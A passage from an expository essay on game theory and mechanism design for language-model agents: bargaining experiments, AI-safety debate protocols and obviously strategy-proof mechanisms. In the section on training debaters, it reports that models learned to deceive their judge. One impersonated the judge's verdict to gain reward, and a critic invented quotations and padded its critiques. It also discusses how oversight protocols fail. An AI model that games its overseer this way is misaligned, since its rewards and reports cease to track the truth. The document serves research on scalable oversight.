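Kang argues that agents built on language models will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if the same game repeats forever. The argument requires each agent to update its beliefs about the other player's strategy by Bayes' rule and eventually to choose a plan close to the best reply to those beliefs.

Language models don't reliably pick the best option, because they choose their words partly at random. Kang therefore models the agent as a sampler. It draws one hypothesis about the other player's strategy, with a probability equal to its current belief in that hypothesis, and plays the best reply to it. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the agent gives hypothesis *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ, this costs it at most

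1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²

compared with the best reply to all its beliefs together. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of one hypothesis and gives another 10 per cent loses at most 0.18. At 99 and 1 per cent, the limit is about 0.02. The randomness thus matters less and less as the agent learns.

The proof for these samplers also relies on several assumptions about the game and the agents:

- Every player sees all past actions.
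- Each agent starts with a finite list of strategies the others might be using, and the true one is on it.
- Play eventually reveals which strategy is the true one, or at least narrows the list to strategies that are equivalent for the agent's own decision.
- The game is not one of a class, which includes rock-paper-scissors, in which learning and best replies can conflict.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy when both players learn, because the other player's strategy includes its whole way of learning and responding. The agent must have that strategy on its list from the start.

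Kang tested the theory by having Qwen3.5-27B play five repeated games against copies of itself, and reports that the results agreed with the theory. The model chose a label for its opponent's strategy from a short menu. A surrounding procedure then simulated several possible replies and selected the one that earned the most, so much of the strategic reasoning took place outside the model. Under the theory, a simpler agent that only predicts the next move and responds to it can reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, but not the cooperation that depends on future rewards and punishments.

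The result doesn't help much with a Moore–Repullo mechanism. It guarantees play close to a Nash equilibrium after the moves that occur, and it doesn't require correct beliefs about moves that never occur. An undetected lie in the buyer's game is a Nash equilibrium, so this guarantee doesn't rule it out. A game that repeats forever also has no last move from which to start backward induction.

### Bargaining by alternating offers

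Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model shows that subgame perfection can give a precise prediction even without a last move. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and bargaining continues until one accepts. Each round of delay multiplies player *i*'s payoff by δᵢ, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient players.

Suppose the first player keeps a share *x* whenever she proposes, and the second keeps *y* whenever he does. Each offers the other exactly what waiting for the next round would be worth, so 1 − *x* = δ₂*y* and 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*. Solving these equations gives

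*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

*Information Bargaining* (2025) explains that in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the second player accepts the first offer at once. If both players lose 10 per cent of the value with each round, the first player gets 52.6 per cent. If the second player loses 20 per cent and the first still loses 10, the first gets 71.4 per cent, because the second has more to lose by waiting.

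People's bargaining fits part of this prediction. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes evidence from more than 25 million negotiations on eBay, where buyers and sellers also alternate offers. More patient buyers paid lower prices, as the theory predicts. But sellers gradually lowered their offers and buyers raised theirs, whereas the theory predicts agreement on the first offer. This delay may not be a mistake, because eBay's users, unlike the players in Rubinstein's model, usually don't know what the item is worth to the other side.

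Language models also seem to reach deals faster when waiting lowers their payoffs. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had nine models bargain as buyers and sellers in a supply chain, with and without discounting the payoffs from later agreements. In the version without discounting, each model negotiated 15 times for each combination of buyer type (two types) and first mover (buyer or seller), for a total of 540 negotiations. Agreement and efficiency remained stable compared with the discounted version, but the models took significantly more rounds to reach a deal.

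That is the direction Rubinstein's theory suggests, since his players settle early only because delayed payoffs are worth less to them. If δ is 1 for both players, his formula becomes zero divided by zero and no longer predicts a particular split. But the prompts without discounting also left out every mention of patience and time pressure, so the models may have responded to the missing words rather than calculated how much a delay would reduce their payoffs.

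Affonso found that models playing one another in negotiation games demanded between 32 and 51 per cent of the total, regardless of how much they cooperated in other games. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 per cent in a game where both players state a demand at the same time and each receives what they demanded if the two demands don't exceed the total. Modest demands make agreement more likely, but two players who each demand 41 per cent leave 18 per cent of the money unclaimed.

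Developers can also have a conventional program calculate an agent's offers, so that the agent can make equilibrium offers even if its language model can't find them. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes such a system for GLEE, a collection of economic games in which players exchange messages. The program starts from Rubinstein's formula in the bargaining game, and the language model writes the messages that go with the offers. The agent still needs a good estimate of how the other side will respond, because an equilibrium offer may fail against someone who doesn't play the equilibrium.

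### Negotiation tournaments

Large competitions test agents against many opponents. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), participants wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents, which then took part in about 120,000 negotiations across several scenarios. The competition followed the model of Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, to which experts submitted strategies. Entries in such competitions reflect the prompt writers' skill as well as the underlying model's behaviour.

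*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports a tournament between nine kinds of software negotiator competing for scarce demand, with an extension to nine agents built on language models. One of the original nine, trained by reinforcement learning in isolated two-party negotiations, made far fewer deals once rivals competed for the same partners. Training the same kind of agent against rivals prevented that drop, but the agent then failed because some of its inputs had different values in the tournament than in training. A test with only two negotiators would have missed both problems, so designers who plan to let several agents use a mechanism at once should test them together.

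### What people expect from a language model

Someone who faces a language model in a mechanism must also guess how it will respond. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) studied such guesses in a laboratory with 72 students. Three players each chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average won £3. If everyone expects everyone else to reason without limit, all choose zero. The students played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2.

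On average, the students chose 29 against people and 23 against the language models. The share choosing zero rose from 4.2 to 15.3 per cent. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize.

The students overestimated these models, both of which chose 50. The mistake didn't hurt the students' chances of winning, because any number below 50 wins against two players who choose 50. Both models are several generations old, so their choices are weak evidence of how current models would play, and people's expectations of models may also have changed.

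The order of the tasks may explain part of the difference, since the students always faced people first and could have learned from thinking about similar games. In one session, no other task came before the game against people. Without that session, the gap between the averages shrinks from 6 points to about 4 and is no longer statistically significant, and the increase in zeros is only marginally significant.

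The two expectations could have opposite effects in the buyer's game. A buyer who thinks an AI seller reasons well might put the chance of a challenge at 5 per cent if she tells the truth and 95 per cent if she lies. She would then expect 32 points from honesty and 22 from lying. If she thinks the seller is cooperative, she might expect it never to challenge the truth and to challenge only half of all lies. She would then expect 35 points from honesty and 40 from lying. These probabilities are illustrative. A guessing game in which everyone moves at once can't show which expectation people would have in a staged mechanism.

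A language model's expectations about people matter just as much when it plays the seller. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tests how well models predict human choices, including 1,788 decisions by people to accept or refuse a language model's offers in a bargaining game based on Rubinstein's. The paper argues that alignment, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, moves models away from describing what people do. A model that expected people to accept every profitable counter-offer would, as the seller, challenge small lies and lose money to the kind of retaliation that Fehr and colleagues observed.

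## Debate and other oversight protocols as staged games

Economists designed most of the games in those experiments for people. AI safety researchers have also designed staged games for AI systems, in the hope of getting honest answers to questions that people can't check directly. The best known is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*:

1. Two AI agents see a question, and each states an answer.
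2. They take turns making short statements for their own answer or against the other's.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who wins. One agent's gain is the other's loss.

Developers would train the agents by self-play, in which a model plays against itself and learns from its wins and losses. After training, an agent can answer questions without a debate. Like the counter-offer in the buyer's mechanism, the debate is meant to make lying unprofitable.

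Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues give theoretical reasons to believe this, but say only experiments can show whether it is true in a particular setting.

### A lie about prime numbers

Irving and colleagues illustrate the argument with counting prime numbers. The range from 1 to 16, for example, contains six primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice says there are seven, and Bob disputes this. The judge can add and can tell whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check the whole range. Alice must therefore divide her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses which half to examine next.

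| Halves | Alice's counts | True counts | Bob chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 and 9–16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–12 and 13–16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–14 and 15–16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15 and 16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could have put the false prime elsewhere, but her counts must add up to her total, so her count for at least one half is false at every split. If she had said six, she could have given true counts throughout, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge. It takes only 20 splits to narrow a range of about a million numbers to a single number.

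If Alice gives a false total, Bob can win by following the false counts down to a single number, because the judge will settle that last claim correctly. Alice can foresee this by reasoning backward, so she gives the true total.

Irving and colleagues turn this into a general theorem about a polynomial-time judge, one whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With perfect play, debate lets such a judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who only checks a single agent's solutions can settle problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy, since real agents won't play perfectly.

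### How the argument compares with the buyer's mechanism

Each of the five premises behind the buyer's honesty has a counterpart in debate.

| Premise | Buyer's mechanism | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Last decision | the buyer takes the offer only if the good is worth it | the judge settles the last small claim correctly |
| Challenger | the seller expects this and challenges lies | Bob expects this and can find the false part |
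| First mover | the buyer expects a challenge to a lie but not to the truth | Alice expects Bob to expose a lie |
| Facts | both sides know the value | both sides know the answer and can check each step |
| Motives | each side cares only about its own money | each side cares only about winning |

In the first row, the buyer makes the last decision, so a lying buyer can protect herself if the seller believes she would refuse the counter-offer. Alice can't threaten Bob this way because the judge makes the last decision.

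The requirement in the third row is also weaker for Alice than for the buyer. An honest buyer loses money if the seller challenges her without good reason, whereas an honest Alice wins no matter how often Bob disputes her counts. Alice is protected because debate is a zero-sum game, meaning that the two players' payoffs always add up to zero.

### What a zero-sum game guarantees

Let *u*(*s*, *t*) be Alice's payoff when she uses strategy *s* and Bob uses *t*. John von Neumann proved that in a finite zero-sum game, if players may choose at random among their strategies,

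max over *s* of min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*) = min over *t* of max over *s* of *u*(*s*, *t*) = *v*.

The number *v* is the value of the game. Alice's equilibrium strategy earns her at least *v* on average against any strategy Bob uses, including foolish and spiteful ones.

If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the prime game has a value of 1 for Alice, who can guarantee a win by counting honestly. If she lies, Bob can guarantee a win by always choosing a false half, whatever he thinks of her reasoning. So no Nash equilibrium includes a lie about the total, and the designer doesn't need subgame perfection to rule out such lies.

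Unlike debate, the buyer's mechanism has an ending that hurts both players. When the good is worth 70, their payoffs add up to 70 in every ending except a refused counter-offer, where each player loses 25 points. Each can threaten the other with that ending, and each has reason to fear it. A cautious buyer may prefer to lie because the worst outcome of lying is better than the worst outcome of telling the truth. In debate, the same caution leads Alice to tell the truth. Resentment doesn't change the prediction in debate either, because hurting the opponent and helping oneself are the same thing.

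The guarantee applies only to a player who carries out the winning strategy without error. If Bob recognises the false half 99 per cent of the time, he follows a lie correctly through 20 splits in about 82 per cent of debates. At 95 per cent accuracy, he does so in only 36 per cent, and Alice wins the other 64 per cent by lying. She still does better by being honest if she makes no errors, but she does better by lying if her honest answers win less than 64 per cent of the time.

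The judge's errors have a different effect, which depends on whether they are random or consistent. Suppose the judge gets the last number wrong one time in ten, at random. An honest count then wins 90 per cent of debates and a false one wins 10 per cent, so the incentive to be honest survives. But if the judge always takes 15 for a prime, Alice wins every time by claiming seven primes, because she can answer truthfully about every number except 15. If she honestly claims six, Bob can win by steering the debate to 15. The zero-sum guarantee still holds, but it now favours the dishonest debater, because the value of the game depends on what convinces this judge.

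Irving and colleagues call this danger belief bias, people's tendency to judge arguments by whether they already agree with the conclusion. They suggest using several judges, training them, or avoiding questions that people judge badly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. The paper also tests whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage. The experiments included only debates in which a trick had already swayed a language model acting as judge, so the results are better evidence of what such tricks can do than of how often they would work.

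### When nobody can find the flaw

The seller in the buyer's mechanism only has to say that a report is false, whereas Bob has to show where it is false, which he may be unable to do even when he is sure. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and in *Debate update* (2020) they called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors and cites a test that proves it without finding them. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, because finding out would be a step towards factoring the number. Splitting the claims further doesn't help, for the same reason.

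Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and neither debater knows which. If Bob can only guess, he finds the error in one debate out of 1,000 and loses to the flawed argument in the other 999. The judge can't side with Bob whenever he insists that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. They were more worried by debates about physics problems, where they could build such arguments for every question they studied. The dishonest debater keeps adding relevant subclaims that are probably true if the answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. With enough subclaims, some are probably false, but the debater doesn't know which ones and so can't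 reveal them.

Obfuscation doesn't contradict the zero-sum theorem. Bob has a winning strategy in the prime game for numbers of any length, but to use it he must know the correct count for each half, and no known method finds such counts quickly for very long numbers. A winning strategy doesn't protect an honest debater if nobody can compute it. The original theorem avoided this problem by assuming the debaters had unlimited computing power.

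### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy is to make Alice write out every step of her computation, as in the simplest protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). Bob then names a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any flaw by going through the list, since each step is easy to check. The protocol also relies on cross-examination, which means questioning separate copies of a debater that can't coordinate their answers.

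For a computation of *T* steps, the honest debater needs time at most on the order of *T* log *T*, and the number of human judgements does not depend on *T*. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The name "doubly efficient" refers to these limits on the honest debater's and the judge's work.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to human judgements that vary from person to person. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study as badly designed. She must state the probability that a human rater would agree that it is badly designed, say three quarters. If Bob objects, raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

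This version requires that the final answer not be too sensitive to the raters. If every rater's probability of saying yes changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer may change by at most *K*δ, where *K* is a fixed number. Under this condition, the honest side wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that figure. The number of human judgements needed grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol's constants require roughly 20 million human judgements on a disputed step, although a tighter proof might need far fewer.

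The protocol works only if Alice can write out the full argument, so it cannot be used, as originally hoped, to judge arguments too long for anyone to write down. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold if the judge were wrong about some questions.

### Letting the challenger be unsure

A later protocol keeps the short path through a long argument but no longer requires the challenger to locate the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

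1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. At the last level, human judgement settles the claim.

Alice scores points when Bob's probabilities for the subclaims are inconsistent with the probability he gave before, provided she has named the direction of his error. The possible reward grows with each round, so an honest Alice who exposes an inconsistency gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

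Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that a factor exists but has no idea where the smallest one lies, so he gives each range a 10 per cent chance of containing it. Alice would have to find a range for which 10 per cent is badly wrong. She can't do this either, so the obfuscation helps her very little.

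The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the depth of the argument, and let ρ measure how sensitive each conclusion is to errors in its subclaims.

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average against any Bob, however powerful.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average payoff to about 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly.

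An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning the majority would take fatal flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100, because an error in any step invalidates it. Only the first half of the theorem requires stability. The protocol may therefore reject a correct but unstable argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer mistake.

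A second theorem concerns the equilibrium that training should reach, a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob plays his best reply. Alice has to commit first because the proof builds Bob's strategy from hers. If the conditions hold on nearly all questions, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of them correctly in every such equilibrium.

"Nearly all" is a strict requirement. Guaranteeing 95 per cent accuracy with ρ = 4 and *d* = 5 requires Alice to have stable arguments that she fully understands for all but about 2.4 questions in a million. Both players must also come within about 2.4 millionths of their best possible payoffs, on a scale from −1 to 1.

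Bob may also need a lot of extra computing power. The bound on it grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim per round, and with ten subclaims this part of the formula alone comes to about ten billion. A trained Bob might need much less. But the proof constructs Bob using the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists, not that training will find him. The first preprint also had an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 version corrects by changing the definition of stability.

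### Judges and prompted debaters

Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment in 2018, using images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, received only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were random. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, it chose the honest debater's answer 88.9 per cent of the time. The lying debater had to commit to one false answer in advance, and the figure fell to 74.4 per cent without that rule. The debaters were search programs that could test moves on the judge before choosing, so they probably played closer to the optimum than most trained agents do.

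Experiments with written debates gave mixed results up to 2024, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Human debaters didn't significantly help judges in 2022. In 2023, skilled human debaters helped, but GPT-4 debaters did not. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate between language models helped judges who couldn't see the text under discussion. A study led by Kenton that year found weaker and less consistent benefits when the judge could see everything.

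Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The last column shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

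| Debater | Judge | Solved alone, debater and judge | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |

The last two changes are not statistically significant. The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, since it is smallest in the first pair, where debate helped. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. They acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a law.

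These conditions correspond to the second and first premises in the debate argument, that the challenger can find the flaw and that the judge can confirm it. As the theory predicts, debate also helped mostly by leading judges to accept fewer wrong solutions. Letting the debaters reply to one another made no measurable difference beyond a single critique, so these experiments give little support to the idea that a long exchange narrows a dispute to one small claim.

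The choice of judge can reverse the effect of debate on accuracy. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they hold. This favours honest debaters, but it helps the truth only when the model's own answer is correct.

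Elasky and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Joshua Engels and others compared four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the overseen system, but all four games succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Training debaters to win

Debaters that are only prompted haven't been rewarded for winning, so they don't test whether the game itself makes agents honest. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model on mathematics problems with a smaller, fixed model as the judge. In the baseline, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. In debate, the same model also learned to play Bob, who criticised the solution before the judge decided. Alice's reward was *r*, the share of the judge's eight votes that favoured her, and Bob's was 1 − *r*.

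| Source of the reward | Alice's best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The more important difference appeared later in training. Without a critic, Alice learned to deceive the judge, for example by inserting comments that looked like the judge's own verdict, and she eventually impersonated the judge in nearly all her solutions. Her rewards rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob as critic, the judge's verdicts continued to track the truth and Alice's accuracy held steady.

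Bob also learned to deceive the judge. In early runs with no length limit, his critiques grew longer and longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think training debaters will probably lead to such manipulation unless the rules restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it here, although a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

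Bob argued more dishonestly when the judge was weaker. He invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply improved both the judge's decisions and Alice's accuracy, even though she resorted to capital letters and accusations of her own. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but they tested prompted models with different judges.

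Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and others (2026), in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The two groups used different models and problems, so nobody yet knows which result is more typical.

In prover–verifier training, a related approach, the prover learns to write solutions that a small model can check. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2024 version by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and others that trains provers in repeated rounds. The method is meant to make the reasoning easy to follow, while debate is meant to produce true conclusions.

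### Whether training reached an equilibrium

The honesty argument is about equilibrium play, so a rise in accuracy alone doesn't confirm it. Kenton and colleagues looked for signs of equilibrium by matching each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and each version of Bob with slightly earlier and later versions of Alice. Alice no longer improved consistently after about 40 per cent of training, nor did Bob after about 25 per cent, and neither seemed to be cycling through the same strategies.

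This shows that learning levelled off, but comparing neighbouring versions from one training run can't rule out a better strategy that neither player had found. Bob in particular probably had room to improve. He became good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones when the researchers trained him on the true answers, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent.

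In the runs without a word limit, Bob's long critiques may well have been close to the best strategy against that judge, so further training could have made the agents less honest even as it brought them closer to an equilibrium. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that if both debaters know the judge's decision rule, and that rule verifies the truth, the proposer always gives the true answer. Neither condition held in these experiments, because the judge made systematic mistakes and the debaters had to learn by trial and error what persuaded it.

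If training succeeds, Bob could also lose the practice at finding errors that keeps Alice honest, as in the off-path learning problem described earlier. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that agents might learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then lose to the next one. That danger was small in the DeepMind experiment, because about a quarter of Alice's solutions were still wrong at her best and Bob always had real errors to find, but it would grow as Alice became more accurate. Replacing Bob with a fixed critic that doesn't need practice is not an obvious solution, because in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests fixed critics did no better than no critic at all.

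## Mechanisms in which the right move needs little foresight

Debate and the buyer's mechanism both need an opponent who can answer a lie. A designer can remove this requirement by using a strategy-proof mechanism, in which the honest move is best whatever the other players do. Players then don't need beliefs about one another, but they still have to notice that honesty is best, which people often fail to do.

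### One auction in two forms

In a second-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one number. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the object is worth $10 to a bidder who is choosing between bids of $10 and $11.

| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding $10 | Gain from bidding $11 |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | $2 | $2 |
| $10.50 | 0 | −$0.50 |
| $12 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding $11 instead of $10 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $10 and $11, and then she wins at a loss. Bidding $10 is therefore a dominant strategy, but to see this she has to compare the two bids against each possible highest rival bid. If she looks only at the possible outcomes of each bid, she sees that $11 could win the object at a low price and $10 could leave her with nothing.

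In an ascending clock auction, bidders stay or leave as the price rises, and the last one left wins at the price where the last rival dropped out. Leaving at $10 therefore has the same effect as bidding $10 in a sealed-bid second-price auction. If a bidder values the item at $10 and the price is $6, leaving earns her nothing, while staying with a plan to leave at $10 earns her nothing at worst and may earn her a profit. Once the price is above $10, she can't gain by staying. She can make both choices without working out what her rivals might do.

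Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, turns this difference into a definition. A strategy *S* is obviously dominant if, for every deviation *S*′, at every point where the two first part,

best possible payoff from *S*′ ≤ worst possible payoff from *S*.

A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every player has an obviously dominant strategy, whatever their preferences. The clock auction meets this definition. The sealed-bid auction does not, because the best result of bidding $11 is a gain of nearly $10, while the worst result of bidding $10 is no gain.

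Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a player can recognise it as dominant knowing only which results each move may lead to, and not how those results depend on what the other players do. Such a player could mistake the second-price auction for one in which the winner pays the third-highest bid, because in both she either wins at a price no higher than her bid or pays nothing. In the third-price auction she can gain by bidding above her value, so she can't tell that bidding her value is dominant in the second-price auction.

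Li also shows that these mechanisms remain obviously strategy-proof if the designer deletes every point that honest players would not reach under any preferences. Moore–Repullo mechanisms lack this property. In the buyer's game, the same deletion would remove the challenge and the counter-offer, which give her a reason to be honest.

### What the clock changes for people

Li tested the theory in the laboratory with three pairs of mechanisms. The mechanisms in each pair lead to the same outcomes when everyone plays their dominant strategy, but only one is obviously strategy-proof. In all three pairs, subjects played the dominant strategy significantly more often in the obviously strategy-proof version, and the difference persisted after they had played each mechanism five times with feedback.

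One pair, the clock auction and the sealed-bid auction, differs in more than obviousness. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) describes a "passive clock", in which subjects submit a sealed bid and then watch a rising clock determine the result. They make the same choice as in the ordinary sealed-bid auction, so the theory predicts no improvement. Yet the passive clock closed about half of the gap in truthful bidding between the sealed-bid auction and a clock auction in which bidders see their rivals leave. The paper attributes this half to a local comparison that the clock prompts, roughly whether a slightly different bid would be better. Obvious strategy-proofness can therefore explain at most the other half, and seeing rivals leave may account for some of that.

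### How far ahead players must trust themselves

A bidder who stays at $6 is safe only if she will leave in time. Under Li's definition, she can count on all her own later moves. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan proposed a stricter scale in 2023, explained in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024). It measures how many of her own future moves a player must plan to see that her present move is safe.

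| Level | Moves to plan | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly obviously strategy-proof | only the present one | accept or refuse an object at a fixed price of $7 |
| One-step simple | the present one and the next | stay in the clock auction at $6, and leave at the next price if need be |
| Obviously strategy-proof | any number | refuse $5, then $1, then $2, to receive $6 |

This kind of foresight concerns only the player's own moves, unlike the limited foresight in the centipede game, where she also has to predict her opponent.

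In the Moore–Repullo mechanism, the buyer can't tell whether to be honest just by planning her own moves, however far ahead she plans. Whether honesty is her best choice depends on when the seller challenges, so honesty isn't even an ordinary dominant strategy. This remains true if the seller can't challenge "high", because an unchallenged lie would still earn the buyer more. The seller's best reply to a false "low" likewise depends on what the buyer does. Only at her last choice can the buyer identify her best move without predicting the seller's behavior.

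The prime-counting debate does better, because honesty is obviously dominant for Alice if the judge makes no mistakes. Honesty guarantees her a win, and no lie could bring her more. But it isn't one-step simple, because she could still lose by making a mistake at any of 20 later splits.

### Dividing twenty units

Brown and colleagues tested a one-step-simple mechanism on 160 students at Texas A&M University. In it, two people divide 20 units of a good, such as hours of tutoring. Each has an ideal amount, which both know, and earns 20 points minus the difference between that amount and what they receive.

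The designer's target is the uniform rule. It starts from 10 units each. If one person wants less than 10 and the other more, the shares move apart until one of them has the ideal amount. Ideals of 5 and 17 thus lead to shares of 5 and 15. If both want less than 10, or both want more, each gets 10. The experiment compared four ways of applying the rule:

- **Direct:** both report their ideal amounts at the same time.
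- **Sequential:** the second person sees the first one's report before making their own.
- **Stepwise:** each person chooses 9, 10 or 11. If one chooses 9 and the other 11, the shares keep moving apart by one unit at a time until someone stops them. Otherwise both get 10.
- **Live feedback:** both report directly, but until time runs out they see each other's tentative reports and the resulting division.

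The direct version is strategy-proof but not obviously strategy-proof. The stepwise version is one-step simple, because someone who moves towards their ideal and stops at the next opportunity can't end up further from it. In the sequential version, the first person has no dominant strategy, and honesty is sure to be best only if the second person then maximises their own payoff. The sequential version therefore relies on a short backward induction.

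| | Direct | Sequential | Stepwise | Live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest play | 35.3% | 34.6% first, 36.8% second | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Optimal play | 71.3% | 60.5% first, 85.5% second | 62.0% | 87.5% |
| Uniform-rule outcome | 48.7% | 53.9% | 43.8% | 73.6% |
| Efficient outcome | 56.4% | 67.1% | 54.7% | 79.9% |
| Share of possible earnings | 93.0% | 93.9% | 90.9% | 96.8% |

"Optimal play" means a best reply to what the other person did. For the first person in the sequential version, it means the report that is best if the second person then maximises their own payoff. The stepwise mechanism did no better than the direct one on any measure of outcomes, although the differences between them were not statistically significant overall. The sequential mechanism did modestly better than both, because second movers used what they saw.

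In the stepwise mechanism, subjects who were moving towards their ideal and should have continued did so about 95 per cent of the time. But only 56.5 per cent of first choices were right, and only 61 per cent of subjects who had reached their ideal stopped there. These mistakes add up. A pair with ideals of 4 and 16 needs two correct first choices, ten correct decisions to continue, and at least one person who stops at the right moment. If the decisions were independent, these rates would give a success rate of about 16 per cent. The observed rate was 19.6 per cent.

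Mistakes in the direct mechanism often did no harm. When both people wanted less than 10, more than half of all possible pairs of reports led to the right division.

Live feedback worked best for every set of ideals, even though it did not change the direct mechanism's payoff rules. Subjects could see which reports paid well as the other person's tentative report changed. Because of those changes, the honest report was often the only one that would have been best against everything the subject saw. This happened in 73 per cent of feedback rounds, but only 13 per cent of the time for second movers in the sequential version, who saw a single fixed report. However, only 24 subjects used live feedback, and the researchers ran the stepwise sessions almost four years after the others, so the exact differences are uncertain.

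### Choosing an arbitrator

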